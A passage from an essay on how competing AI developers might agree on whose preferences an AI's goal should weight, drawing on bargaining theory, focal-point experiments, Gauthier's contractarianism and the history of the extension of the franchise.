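A critic with some sympathy for this approach raised two problems. The first was that people who discuss CEV don't normally justify it this way. Habryka replied by quoting Arbital's passage about slap-fights. The second was that real bargaining would drastically overrepresent powerful people, such as AI company employees and heads of state. The critic knew of no bargain that had ended with everyone in the world weighted equally, and noted that most democracies don't weight even their own citizens equally.

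Habryka agreed that the bargaining problem was hard but gave two main reasons for still favouring equal weight. The first was that fighting over the world seemed so much worse to him than any reasonable allocation that he didn't want to quibble over the details. He thought that more complicated proposals would make agreement harder, and that people might race to build a powerful AI first while they argued over the terms. He would support another rule if it were a stronger focal point, but "each alive human one vote" seemed to him the strongest.

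His second reason was that simple rules are easier to audit. Everyone else will want to inspect the instructions that the builder of a shared AI gives it. An instruction to count every person equally is short, and an inspector can notice if someone has added an exception. To check a long schedule of negotiated weights, the inspector also needs to know how the parties arrived at each number. Earlier, B's willingness to sign depended on how likely A was to keep its word, so a rule that makes cheating easier to detect has some value even to a party that would prefer another division.

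But ease of auditing is a reason to prefer simple rules in general, and "half to A and half to B" is simpler than a rule covering eight billion people. Checking that a machine has correctly worked out what all those people would want also takes much more than a short instruction.

The critic still expected a small number of powerful people, some of them representing nations, to negotiate an ad hoc distribution. He thought equal weight was too implausible to discuss as a practical solution. Habryka replied that an AI that gave people very unequal weight was also implausible, because people would panic, race and probably lose most of the future. He also asked why it was so hard to imagine taking one person, one vote a step further, when many countries already come surprisingly close to it.

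Other commenters pointed out that no country holds a referendum on whether to fire nuclear weapons. A reply suggested that this is because nuclear decisions may have to be made in minutes, while deciding on an AI's values needn't be so rushed. The distinction is fair, but governments also make many slow decisions, such as whether to sign a treaty, without asking the public directly.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The critic was predicting what negotiators would agree to, while Habryka was also explaining which rule he would support. Another commenter argued more explicitly for supporting equal weight, on the grounds that the powerful will try to skew the outcome and everyone else needs a simple demand to unite behind. If vegans insist on votes for animals, Mormons on infinite weight for God and ancestor worshippers on votes for their great-grandparents, the coalition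 falls apart and the powerful get their way. Equality can be a good demand even if nobody expects to achieve all of it.

The coalition still needs some influence over the talks. A commenter in the thread guessed that neither side of the argument would hear about the talks until they were over. Someone replied that AI companies are already choosing values for the models they release, probably by much the same process they will use for the most important model, and that outsiders are hearing about it.

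### When arguing costs more than inequality

Habryka's first reason depends on how destructive the alternative is. To see how much, we can vary the chance that a race between A and B ends in disaster, while holding fixed the 90 units they would share and A's odds of winning a race. Suppose B offers A an equal split of 45 units each. A can accept, or hold out for what Nash's rule would give it, at some extra risk that the talks collapse and the race begins.

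| Chance that a race ends in disaster | A expects from racing | A gets under Nash's rule | A should take the 45 if holding out adds a risk of collapse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 44 | 61.5 | 94% |
| 60% | 32 | 57 | 48% |
| 75% | 20 | 52.5 | 23% |
| 90% | 8 | 48 | 7.5% |

If a race would almost certainly end in disaster, A gains only 3 units by holding out and could lose 37, so even a modest chance that the talks collapse makes the equal split attractive. At a 45 per cent chance of disaster, A should hold out unless doing so would almost certainly end the talks. At the 30 per cent used earlier, A wouldn't accept an equal split in any case.

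Habryka believes that racing would probably sacrifice most of the future, so his conclusion makes sense on his assumptions. One commenter asked whether anyone had demonstrated even a 50 per cent chance of that, and no one in the thread did. A developer who puts the risk at 20 per cent has no reason to accept Habryka's conclusion, even if it understands the argument perfectly.

### Who loses from equal shares

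The table gives A half of the control. Giving equal weight to each of the eight billion people alive would leave A, a single company or government, with far less. If A is a company with 5,000 employees, their combined share would be less than one part in a million.

A reader commenting on Arbital's article objected that if the purpose of not being a jerk is to let people cooperate instead of fighting over AI, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weights would instead massively reduce the influence of particular people, including almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so the people who could most easily wreck the agreement would give up the most.

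The reader considered the reply that AI will create so much wealth that nobody will need to fight over it. This seemed right for people who mainly want happy, normal lives, because a tiny fraction of a vastly richer world's wealth could give them a good house, good health and time with their family. But many people also have preferences about what happens in the rest of the world. Someone who wants as many happy beings as possible, or as much untouched wilderness, can always use more resources, and so can the people whose plans conflict with theirs.

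Equal weight can still appeal to A if A would like what other people want. In the original example, A would accept any shared AI worth more to it than about 62 per cent of full control, and an AI that serves everyone equally might exceed that threshold. If racing had a 90 per cent chance of disaster, the threshold would fall to 9 per cent.

Extrapolation helps the strategic case for CEV if people disagree mainly because some of them have the facts wrong or haven't heard the best arguments. A can then expect a good result from an AI in which it has almost no weight. If people would still disagree however much they thought, A would be giving up most of what it wants. Nobody has run CEV, so A has to guess which is true, and an optimistic A will be much more willing to agree than a suspicious one.

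### Rival rules

The same reader doubted that equal weight for living people was a particularly strong focal point. They imagined five people, each with an argument for a different rule. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive, and Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight to depend on current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to include every human who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations.

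The reader also asked what a person should do if they became dictator of the world tomorrow and didn't want to be a jerk. The new dictator might divide all resources equally or leave everything as it was, and people would have reasonable objections to both. Leaving things alone is as easy to describe as equality, and it has an advantage in negotiations because the people with the most to lose already have what it would give them.

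Another possibility is to weight people by what they contributed to the AI. This gives researchers and funders a reason to take part, but someone has to decide what counts as a contribution. Arbital mentions several measures, including how much a person actually did and how much they could reasonably have expected to achieve. An engineer whose promising project failed would do badly on the first measure and well on the second. A country that could have bombed the data centre but chose not to might also claim to have contributed.

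A third approach is to let people buy their share. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom proposes that companies develop AGI under government oversight and sell shares to investors around the world. Foreign governments and citizens would then have a stake in the project's success and less reason to oppose it. The proposal covers who owns and governs the developer, not whose preferences go into the AI's goal, but a developer could weight people's preferences by their shareholdings.

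Investment is open to more people than a negotiation between two governments, and it uses institutions that already exist. But it would give people very unequal weight. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the richest tenth of adults owned 76 per cent of the world's wealth and the poorest half owned 2 per cent. If everyone invested the same proportion of their wealth, the poorest half would have 2 per cent of the weight, compared with 50 per cent under one person, one share.

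| Rule | Who does well | Why powerful parties might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per living person | People in large, poor populations | It is simple, and they may expect others to want similar things |
| Weight by current influence | Governments and the rich | It leaves them roughly where they are |
| Weight by contribution | Researchers, funders and chip makers | It rewards the people the project needs |
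| Weight by investment | The rich | It raises money and gives outsiders a stake |

International institutions weight their members in different ways. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu and India each have one vote. In the Security Council, five countries have a permanent veto, which the main victors of the Second World War secured for themselves when they designed the organisation. Votes in the International Monetary Fund depend largely on the size of each member's economy. None of these bodies gives every person equal weight, which supports the critic's prediction. But the General Assembly shows that states can accept equality among themselves when a body's powers are limited.

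### How well focal points work

The idea of a focal point comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported asking people to choose heads or tails and try to match a partner they couldn't talk to. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. Neither choice was better, but people usually say "heads" before "tails", and each person could expect their partner to notice that.

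Schelling then gave the partners different interests. If both chose heads, one would get $3 and the other $2, and if both chose tails, the amounts would be reversed. Heads was still chosen by 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other. Two people paired at random would have matched about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first version. These results come from informal surveys about imaginary money.

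Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested the idea in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. Each subject chose X or Y and was paid only if a partner chose the same letter. In one version, both got $5 for a match on either letter. In the others, one partner got slightly or substantially more for a match on X, and the other got more for a match on Y.

| Payoffs for a match | Chance that a random pair would match |
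|---|---|
| $5 each | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 47% |

Two people tossing coins would match half the time, so a difference of ten cents made subjects do worse than chance. Most people in each role chose the letter that paid their partner the extra ten cents, which led to mismatches. With larger differences, most chose the letter that paid themselves more, which also led to mismatches. X was just as prominent as before, but subjects now had the difference in pay to think about too, and they couldn't be sure how their partner would respond to it.

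This weakens the case that a prominent label could settle a dispute over AI, where the differences between rules are worth far more than ten cents. Later experiments are more encouraging. In *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems* (Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui, 2013), pairs of people who couldn't talk to each other claimed valuable discs laid out on a table. The position of the discs still helped them coordinate when their interests conflicted, though less than when they didn't.

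In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (2014), the same four economists let pairs negotiate before a deadline. The pairs strongly tended to choose a division that wasted nothing and was as equal as possible, even when the layout of the table suggested a different one. When two divisions met both criteria equally well, the pairs often used the layout to choose between them.

The later study is closer to Habryka's argument, because negotiators over AI would be able to talk, and equality describes what each party gets, whereas a label like X is arbitrary. But each subject in the study was one person bargaining with one other, while negotiators over AI would first have to decide what to make equal. One share per country would give China and the United States equal weight, but one share per person would give China about four times as much, because its population is about four times as large.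 An American negotiator could defend equal shares per country as the obvious form of equality, and a Chinese negotiator could say the same of equal shares per person.

Subjects in these experiments also got nothing if they failed to agree, whereas A has a fallback, which would probably shift the division in its favour. The evidence makes it plausible that equality would influence a deal over AI, especially between parties of similar strength. But it gives little reason to think that a few powerful negotiators would agree on equal weight for eight billion people who have no part in the negotiation.

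### The "selfish bastards" problem

Even people who favour equal weight might hesitate if they thought humanity would use it badly. Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose Fred is paying Grace to build an AI that will run CEV, and Evelyn has decided not to oppose them. The three of them find out that 90 per cent of people, however long they thought about it, would want a world where they could enslave and hurt artificial beings. Those people want this so strongly that the other 10 per cent couldn't outweigh them by caring more.

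The usual reasons for sharing control then stop applying. Fairness to the 90 per cent must be weighed against fairness to the artificial beings. Fred and Grace needn't fear losing the majority's support, because in this example the majority neither supported the project nor could stop it. They also can't justify sharing control as deferring to a wiser judgement than their own, because they think the result is worse.

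The developers could look at the result before running it and overrule anything they found abhorrent. But that brings back the temptation CEV is meant to remove. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build such a system, look at the future it would create, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. Overruling it would impose their own mistakes on everyone who comes later, but if they refuse to look and have made a technical error, the machine may destroy them. One compromise is to let a single person see the result and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests this person might sit in a room rigged with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that no other information gets out.

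Arbital's main suggestion replaces that person with a second extrapolation, which works as a contributors' veto:

1. The AI works out what everyone alive would want, with equal weight for each person.
2. It works out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by their contributions, and asks whether they would accept the first result. They can say only yes or no.
3. If they would reject it, the AI repeats the first step but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had unchecked power.
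4. The contributors get another yes-or-no vote. If they would reject this result too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

An ordinary veto would give contributors strong bargaining power, which Arbital tries to prevent in two ways. When the AI works out what everyone wants, it removes any worry about the coming vote, so people don't adjust their wishes to please the contributors. When it consults the contributors, it removes any thought that they might get something better by refusing. They are supposed to reject a result only if it is horrible in itself, not because they would prefer the next option.

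Leaving out people's ruthless side also has a justification. If someone complains that the AI ignored the part of them that would have ignored everyone else, the contributors can answer that this was fine by that part's own standards. Arbital calls this poetic justice. The filter applies to everyone, so it might also remove some of the contributors' own wishes.

Still, the veto gives the people who built the AI a power that nobody else has. They can rule out futures they consider horrible, though they can't choose the future, and what they consider horrible will depend on who they are. A company's researchers and investors may be much more alarmed than most of the world by the end of private property, or much less alarmed by the end of a religion. Weighting votes by contribution adds to this, because the largest funder gets the largest say.

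The veto also makes the agreement less simple. A government that hears "everyone counts equally, unless the builders object" will probably want its own veto, and so will a religious movement with a billion members. If ten groups each had a veto and an independent 10 per cent chance of using it, the first result would avoid a veto only about 35 per cent of the time.

Arbital defends the contributors' special position by arguing that nobody should use the contributors' own power against them, and that fairness doesn't oblige them to run something they would regret having built. A government that could have stopped the project but let it continue could make the same argument, but the uncontacted tribe could not, because it had no power to contribute or withhold.

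## People and animals with nothing to bargain with

Long before AI, philosophers faced the difficulty of protecting people who have no power when they tried to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. The most developed attempt is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). If Gauthier's theory protected people who have nothing to offer, the incentive to cooperate might protect them in the design of an AI too.

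### Keeping agreements out of self-interest

Gauthier wanted morality to be "generated as a rational constraint from the non-moral premises of rational choice", a phrase that the political theorist Margaret Moore quotes. In his lecture *The Incompleat Egoist*, he contrasted this with the work of John Rawls, who used rational choice as a tool for building a theory of justice. Gauthier treated moral theory as part of the theory of rational choice, so he couldn't start by assuming that people care about fairness or one another.

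Gauthier started from the prisoner's dilemma. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest payoff, and so defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who are disposed to cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. According to MacIntosh in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier claimed that people get the most utility they practically can by acquiring the second disposition, and that it is then rational to act on it.

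Whether people benefit from pretending to be cooperative and then cheating depends on how well others can read them. Pretending would work if nobody could read anyone else and fail if everybody could read everyone perfectly. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can see what they are like fairly often but not always.

The robbers' payoffs show how much translucency he needs. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in a population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, for 3 each, and q the chance that one of them trusts a straightforward maximiser, who then gets 4 and leaves the victim with 0. In every other meeting both defect and get 1. The average payoffs are then

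constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward maximiser: 1 + 3rq

Constraint is the better strategy when p/q is greater than 1 + 1/(2r), where p is the chance that constrained people recognise each other, q is the chance that cheats fool them, and r is the constrained share of the population. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than twice q. If only a tenth is, p must be more than six times q. Gauthier's argument is therefore strongest in a population that is already fairly cooperative. It is also weaker for a gifted liar, who has less to lose by cheating than someone whose lies are easy to detect.

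Even someone who gains by being trustworthy may gain more by breaking a particular promise later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma that Jean Hampton raised for Thomas Hobbes and that also applies to Gauthier. If rational people can't cooperate before they have an agreement because each would cheat, the same reasoning should make them cheat afterwards. Gauthier eventually gave up the idea that rational people maximise. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*, he came to think a theory based on cooperation and Pareto optimality should replace it. But both versions of his theory concern people who have something to gain from each other, and the later one brings nobody new into the agreement.

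Those who do cooperate still have to divide the gains. Under Gauthier's rule, they choose the agreement that minimizes the largest concession, measured as the fraction of its maximum possible gain that a party gives up. With two parties this is Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, so A and B again get 66 and 24.

### Does self-interest forbid exploitation?

A strong party might get better terms by robbing or enslaving the other before they bargain. Gauthier rules this out with the Lockean proviso, adapted from John Locke. Under it, nobody may improve their own position by making someone else worse off than if the two had never interacted. A factory that poisons a village's river makes the villagers worse off in this sense, but refusing to hire them does not. The proviso does let people make someone else worse off when that is the only way to avoid becoming worse off themselves.

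In the race example, the proviso would forbid A from threatening sabotage but would still let A race, because standing aside would leave A much worse off than if B had never existed.

The harder question is why a self-interested party would accept the proviso. Suppose a strong farmer forces a weaker neighbour to work his land. After paying for guards, the strong farmer has 8 and the neighbour has 1. If they worked separately and in peace, each would have 4. If they cooperated willingly, they would need no guards and would produce 12 between them. Under Gauthier's rule they split the gain evenly, but the result depends on where they start:

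| | Strong farmer | Weaker farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced labour | 8 | 1 |
| Agreement that starts from forced labour | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Working separately | 4 | 4 |
| Agreement that starts from working separately | 6 | 6 |

Gauthier argued, with a story about masters and slaves, that the arrangement in the second row wouldn't last. Once the guards have gone, the weaker farmer can make 4 alone, so he has no reason to keep working for 2.5. Agreements that rest on coercion need the coercion to continue. This argument appeals to self-interest, and it does show that the strong farmer can't dismiss the guards and keep 9.5.

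But he can keep the guards and the 8 he already has, which is more than the 6 he would get under the proviso. He has a reason to accept 6 only if the forced labour is likely to collapse or become much more expensive. If he could call the guards back within the hour, the neighbour might go on working for 2.5 out of fear.

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, whom Eriksson (2022) quotes in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, thinks Gauthier's starting point already contains too much of the morality Gauthier hoped to derive. People who respect each other's property before they have agreed on anything already have one of the main benefits of agreement. Weak parties could refuse to deal with anyone who breaks the proviso, but strong parties could also refuse to deal with anyone who insists on it, and self-interest alone doesn't determine whose refusal succeeds.

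Gauthier conceded that a side with better technology can often break the proviso and get the other side to acquiesce, and that his argument assumes an equality that such differences remove. Self-interest may well support something like the proviso between rough equals, who would both lose from raids and reprisals, but Gauthier needs fairness to support it between a strong party and a weak one.

### Big and Little

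The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests the theory with two men called Big and Little. Each can create one happy day for himself or give the other man two. Big can also create three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. Big cares only about his own happiness.

| | Big's happy days | Little's happy days |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps his own | 1 | 1 |
| Each gives to the other | 2 | 2 |
| Little gives, Big keeps his own | 3 | 0 |
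| Big burns Little | 3 | Little dies in the fire |

Fair cooperation would give Big two days, and burning Little gives him three. Little could offer to become Big's servant, handing over two days and getting nothing back. That would only match what Big gets from the fire, and if the fire were worth slightly more, Little could not match it. In general, if Little can give Big g days, Big does best to burn him whenever the fire is worth more than 1 + g. The less Little can give, the less the fire has to be worth for Big to burn him, and if Little can give nothing, anything better than one happy day is enough.

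The proviso doesn't protect Little from the fire, even though burning people worsens their position about as much as anything can, because it governs only how Big must treat someone he wants to cooperate with. If Big bargained with Little under the proviso, he couldn't use the fire as a threat, and they would each end up with two days. Big does better by not bargaining. The proviso therefore makes Little a less attractive partner, because it limits what Big could get out of him.

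Someone who didn't know whether he would be Big or Little would forbid the fire. Contractualists use this reasoning, but Gauthier's bargainers know who they are. Gauthier was also ready to accept conclusions that offend people's moral intuitions. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) quotes a passage in which he tells readers who object on those grounds to ask what weight such an objection can have if morality is to fit within rational choice. His position is consistent, but his theory doesn't derive equal concern for everyone from self-interest.

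### Who drops out

Gauthier wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) traces this thought to David Hume. Hume imagined creatures who could reason but were too weak in body and mind to make us feel their resentment. He thought that we ought to treat them gently, but that justice would place no restraint on us and they could own nothing. He added that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to see the native peoples this way, and had thrown off even the restraints of humanity.

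In *Why Not Noah's Ark?* (1989), the political philosopher Brian Barry grants that Hume's account explains a great deal if we read it as a description of when moral rules actually restrain people. It explains why victorious armies have killed and enslaved the defeated, why settlers nearly exterminated native peoples in North America and Australia, and how humans treat other animals. But Barry objects to treating this pattern as a theory of what justice requires.

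Animals are the clearest case of having nothing to bargain with. Barry argues that if morality consists of restraints people accept in exchange for restraint by others, it can't include any direct duty not to make animals suffer. We can train a dog not to bite, which benefits both us and the dog, but the dog hasn't agreed to behave in return for good treatment.

People who don't exist yet can't help or harm anyone alive today either. A contractarian might reply that generations overlap. Today's adults will need younger people to look after them in old age, and those people will need the generation after them. This gives each generation a reason to treat the next one well, but little reason to avoid harms that skip generations. If a company buries waste that will leak in 300 years, nobody the company ever deals with will suffer from the leak.

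Barry noticed an odd result in Rawls's work, which relies partly on mutual advantage. Rawls based duties to future people on living people's concern for their descendants, but held that cruelty to animals is wrong whatever anyone feels about it. On this view, if living people cared nothing for their remote descendants, their only reason not to leave them a poisoned planet would be that the poison would probably make future animals suffer too.

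People with severe disabilities can be excluded even when they have something to offer. Eriksson points out that most people who need a great deal of support can do something for others. But the others still lose by including them if they contribute less than they need to receive. People can also gain inclusion by being dangerous, since others will offer them benefits in exchange for not doing harm, but someone who could do little damage even if they tried doesn't have this leverage.

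Allen Buchanan argued in 1993 that a contract-based theory can exclude whole classes of people from justice by treating them as unable to contract. Eva Kittay later added that such a theory tends to underestimate the needs of their caregivers. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), held that these theories conflate who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. Children and people with severe cognitive disabilities may be unable to negotiate rules, but this doesn't show that the rules shouldn't be for their benefit.

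Some philosophers have tried to bring people with disabilities back in by pointing to what they contribute:

- Whether an impairment disables someone depends on their surroundings. A wheelchair user can do most jobs in a building with ramps, so it may pay everyone to build them. But self-interested people will build them only if the extra contributions are worth more to them than the cost.
- Anyone can become disabled, so everyone has a reason to buy insurance. This covers people who become disabled later. If someone is disabled from birth, healthy people already know that they aren't that person and have no reason to pay equal premiums.
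- People who rely on care can help to build trust, which benefits everybody. Eriksson answers that able-bodied people can be trusting too, and that disabled people vary in this as much as anyone else.
- They can give their carers love. Eriksson thinks this would make for very unhealthy relationships, because one person's survival would depend on making the other feel loved, while the other could be cruel and lose nothing.

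Many disabled people contribute as much as anyone, and Eriksson gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking. These arguments reduce the number of people left out, but some remain.

### Punishing those who don't share

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, tried to answer the objection without giving up the appeal to self-interest, and he developed the answer in his book *Strategic Justice*. Eriksson explains the game it relies on. People meet repeatedly in pairs, with a new partner each time. One is the provider, who produces a good and decides how much of it to offer. The other is the recipient, who may be active or inactive. An active recipient can reject the offer and destroy the good, but an inactive one, like someone who is ill, can do nothing. Everyone's role changes at random.

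Now suppose people follow a rule that providers offer half to anyone who is innocent and nothing to anyone who is guilty. A person becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half. Active recipients reject any offer from a guilty provider, even a generous one. A provider who keeps everything from an inactive recipient gains today, but afterwards other people give him nothing and destroy what he produces.

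Because everyone is sometimes inactive, this rule is better for everyone than one that lets providers ignore inactive recipients. Vanderschraaf calculated that even a provider who always happens to meet inactive recipients gains from equal sharing if he is inactive himself more than about 29 per cent of the time. People who are inactive all their lives also get half under the rule.

The weak point is easier to see in a simpler game, which Sugden based on British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers collected money for sick colleagues. Suppose one of 100 workers falls sick each month. Everyone else who can pay gives £1, and each pound is worth three times as much to the sick worker as to the giver. Ten of the workers fall sick as often as the rest but can never pay.

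| Rule | Average monthly gain for each worker who can pay |
|---|---|
| No collections | £0 |
| Collect for everyone | £1.68 |
| Collect only for workers who can pay | £1.78 |

Each month, a worker who can pay has a 1 in 100 chance of being the sick one. If that happens, the worker receives £89, which is worth £267 to someone who is ill, so the benefit averages £2.67 a month. The worker pays £1 in 99 months out of 100 under the inclusive rule, and in 89 months out of 100 under the exclusive rule.

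The group can enforce the inclusive rule by refusing to help anyone who skipped the last collection, whoever it was for. Skipping saves £1 and risks losing an average of £2.67 the next month, so paying is worthwhile if the scheme has more than about a 37 per cent chance of continuing. Vanderschraaf is right that self-interested people can sustain a practice that protects those who will never repay them, and that these self-interested people would be much worse off without a scheme.

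Eriksson objects that Vanderschraaf's argument doesn't explain why the workers would choose that practice. Each of the 90 would be 10 pence a month better off if they all agreed to leave out the other ten, and the same punishment would enforce that rule just as well. With a suitable system of punishments, self-interested people can keep up almost any practice, even one that makes everyone contribute to a statue of the foreman. To exclude the ten, the workers do need to know who will never be able to pay, but Eriksson thinks this is usually easy to tell.

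Van Schoelandt separates three complaints about basing justice on mutual advantage: that it can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game answers only the first. Van Schoelandt concedes the second and thinks a guarantee may be too much to ask of any conception of justice. He leaves the third to further research.

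The same analysis applies to rivals who are designing an AI together. By punishing any developer who tampers with the terms, they could sustain an agreement that the AI will account for everyone's preferences, or one that it will account only for their own.

Sugden explains why real communities might choose the kinder rule. Once people are used to the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute, it is a small step to "everyone who isn't sick should contribute if they can". Most people would also find it inhumane to shut out colleagues who can't pay. Both explanations are plausible, but they depend on habit and sympathy, so they don't show that self-interest is enough.

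### Duties outside the agreement

Sugden isn't troubled by this, because he reads Hume as saying that justice is only part of morality. For Hume, justice covers property, trade and promises. A father's duty to look after his children comes instead from natural affection and people's disapproval of fathers who lack it. Hume also thought the rich have a moral obligation to share what they don't need with the destitute. Such a duty of humanity could be as strict as the duty to repay a debt. Sugden notes that British parishes at the time were legally required to support the destitute out of local property taxes.

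Rawls took a similar view of animals. He wrote that their capacity for pleasure and pain clearly gives us duties of compassion, but that these duties lie outside the theory of justice. Barry thought this conclusion was perhaps not unreasonable.

This reply defends Hume well, but it doesn't help Gauthier much, since he wanted to give reasons to people who feel no compassion. It doesn't help the self-interested case for an inclusive AI either. A developer who includes the uncontacted tribe out of a sense of humanity is doing what Hume would want, but not because of the incentive to cooperate. And if several owners negotiate the AI's goal, duties of humanity will affect the result only if at least one owner cares enough to raise them.

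### Relying on people who care

Most parents love their children, and many people love animals, so the weak may get a good deal of indirect weight through people who have direct weight. Habryka relied on this when he argued that animals need no direct weight in an AI's goal.

The argument is stronger than it may look. If 5 per cent of people each used half of their influence to help animals, animals would get 2.5 per cent of the total, which could achieve a lot where other people have little at stake. Barry, following the philosopher Peter Singer, notes that giving animals' interests almost any weight would require radical changes to farming, animal experiments, hunting and zoos. If an AI could make meat that tasted the same without raising animals, most meat-eaters would lose very little.

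Where people have a lot at stake, 2.5 per cent won't be enough, and there is reason to doubt that sympathy will reach the animals that need it. Barry observes that people's concern for animals varies greatly between times and places. It goes mostly to pets and similar animals, while those we class as food, game or pests get little. Most of the suffering in farms and laboratories is a by-product of making money or publishing papers, so the people who cause it needn't be cruel in the rest of their lives. *Moral Alignment* raises the concern that an AI could serve human goals faithfully and ignore farmed animals, shrimp and insects because most humans do.

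Protection that depends on other people's love can also end. Eriksson points out that severely disabled children usually have parents who would fight for them, but the parents are likely to die first, and only some of those children will have a partner or friend to take over. The people who care also can't help if they have no influence. If A and B alone decide an AI's goal, animal lovers have no effect on it unless A or B is one of them or has a reason to listen to them.

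Caring about others can also weaken a person's bargaining position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Susan Dimock's worry that people who care about others can be exploited through that concern, especially women, because most cultures train them to put others first. The threat to mistreat animals that Moorhouse and MacAskill imagined would exploit people's concern in the same way.

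The protection is more secure if an agreement gives animals moral standing of their own. In an example in the same encyclopedia article, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. If Jane then harms Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. The owners of an AI could similarly give animals direct weight by making the animals' own preferences part of its goal.

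But the protection still depends on Bob caring enough at the start to ask for it, having enough bargaining power to insist, and thinking of animals other than dogs. A commenter on *Moral Alignment* thought it unjust to make humans the only source of values, but had trouble with the alternative too, because few people want a mollusc's values to count as much as their own. The commenter imagined a future society in which only a quarter of the thinking, feeling beings are human. An AI that followed humans' considered wishes would count the other three-quarters properly only if enough humans concluded that it should. The commenter doubted that even idealised humans would agree with people who care about shrimp.

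## How AI changes who has bargaining power

Gauthier's theory leaves out people who can neither help nor harm anyone. Most adults aren't in that position today, because they do the work, pay the taxes and staff the police and the army. If AI took over most of those jobs, many more people could have little to offer and no way to resist.

Habryka pointed to "one person, one vote" as a sign that equal weight for everyone isn't far-fetched. How reassuring that precedent is depends on why the people in power gave others the vote.

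### Why elites extended the vote

In 1831 England had 13 million people, and about 344,000 men could vote. Parliament extended the vote to more men in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and by 1928 all women could vote too. Most of the new voters were poorer than the old ones and had reason to want higher taxes on the rich, so it is odd that a parliament of rich men gave them the vote.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich gave the poor the vote because they feared revolution and the poor would not have believed any other promise. In its model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt, but each year there is a probability q that they could overthrow the government and seize whatever wealth survives the fighting. When that danger arises, the rich can hand over some money, or they can extend the vote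 and let the poor set taxes from then on. Handing over money costs the rich less, but the poor know the payments will stop as soon as the danger passes.

Suppose a poor worker gets 10 a year without transfers and 14 when the rich pay the highest tax the government can collect. A revolution would give each worker 12 a year for ever. Workers value next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's. If the rich keep power and pay the full transfer only in dangerous years, starting with this one, a worker's prospects are worth the same as a steady income of

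10 + 4 × (0.1 + 0.9q)

The promise of transfers is worth 12 a year, enough to prevent a revolt, when q, the share of years that are dangerous, is about 0.44. If only one year in five is dangerous, the promise is worth about 11.1 a year, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If three years in five are dangerous, it is worth about 12.6, and the rich can prevent a revolt by paying transfers while keeping their power.

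The poor are more likely to get the vote when they can rarely threaten the rich. A well-organised working class can extract money whenever it likes, so it doesn't need the permanent guarantee that the vote provides. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's most developed socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

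In the model, the rich don't need to offer workers anything if a revolt would leave the workers with less than the 10 they already have. Workers who already have the vote are safe, but only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it away. They defend this assumption by arguing that people become harder to exclude once they have formed political parties.

### Was it really fear?

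The British evidence seems to fit the model. Riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867, and Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first, said he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". But politicians might cite the threat of revolution to win an argument without much believing in it.

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked for a better test in revolutions abroad, which may frighten rulers even if nothing has changed in their own country. Using data on European countries from 1820 to 1938, they found that each additional revolutionary event in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and a 75 per cent rise in the odds of a major suffrage reform. Hidden differences between countries, such as reform already being likely in those with unstable neighbours, could explain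 the whole result only if they mattered at least two and a half times as much as all the measured differences, including income, education and war.

Evidence from a single vote suggests that fear mattered less. On 22 March 1831, the House of Commons passed the second reading of the Reform Bill by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared how members voted with events in their constituencies. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, petitions and peaceful meetings had more, and rural riots had none. Some members supported the bill because they or their counties stood to gain from it. Because the bill passed by one vote, any of these influences could have been decisive.

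An earlier study by the same two economists found that rural riots helped reformers win the general election later that year. In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) disputes this result, arguing that it depends on assuming the riots had the same effect everywhere, when their effect varied from place to place.

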